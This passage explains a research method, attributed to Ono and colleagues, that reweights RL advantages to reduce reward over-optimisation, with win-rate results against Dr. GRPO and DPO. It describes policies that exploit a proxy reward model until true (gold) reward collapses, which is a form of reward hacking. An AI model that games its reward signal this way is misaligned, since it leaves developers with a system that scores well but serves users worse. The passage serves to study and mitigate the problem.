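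Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error in w that the developer wants to allow for. With ε = 0.05, a response with Δ = 0.5 keeps 90% of its advantage and one with Δ = 0.1 keeps half. If Δ is below ε, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses direction for that response. In the main summarisation experiment, the best setting reversed the update for 40% of the responses in each batch.

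A small advantage makes Δ small, so the method tends to discount near-ties. Ono and colleagues found that the size of the advantage explained more of the discounting than the response's distance from the group's average features did. An inflated score of 5.0 has a large advantage, so it may not be discounted unless the response's features are also very unusual. Ranks, by contrast, limit the effect of an inflated score but magnify the differences between nearly tied responses.

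This method has the most direct evidence about the peak, because the researchers tracked results from a gold model's comparisons throughout training. They tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using groups of eight responses. An 8-billion-parameter gold model compared its summaries with human-written ones. Before reinforcement learning, the Pythia model won 15.7% of these comparisons.

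| Method | Best win rate during training | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Sign-based weights | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Under Dr. GRPO, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed. Even at that peak, the policy had lower gold reward than the one the sign-based weights produced at the end of training. The sign-based weights therefore gave a higher peak and a much smaller decline. Their peak did not clearly come at a higher KL divergence, because the policy reached comparable or better gold reward at a fraction of Dr. GRPO's divergence.

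Most of the benefit came from discounting small advantages. A version that used the size of the advantage but not the distance between features finished at 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. This supports the view that near-ties contribute to over-optimisation, at least with a small reward model trained on few comparisons.

The gains depended on the settings. With a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the weights. Reversing only 10% of responses gave a final win rate of 20.3%, no better than Dr. GRPO. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3, also preferred the new method to Dr. GRPO by a wide margin, so the result does not depend on one gold model.

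Results with other policies were less dramatic. On summaries, the weights raised the final win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 63.6% to 72.0%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model finished at 66.0% with the weights and 66.9% without. On general instructions, Dr. GRPO lowered the Qwen model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the weights raised it to 48.6%.

Ono and colleagues also varied the number of responses in each group while keeping the total batch size constant. Dr. GRPO finished at 26.2% with groups of four, 21.0% with eight and 23.2% with 16, so comparing more responses at once did not prevent the collapse. With sign-based weights, the figures were 54.7%, 60.0% and 57.4%.
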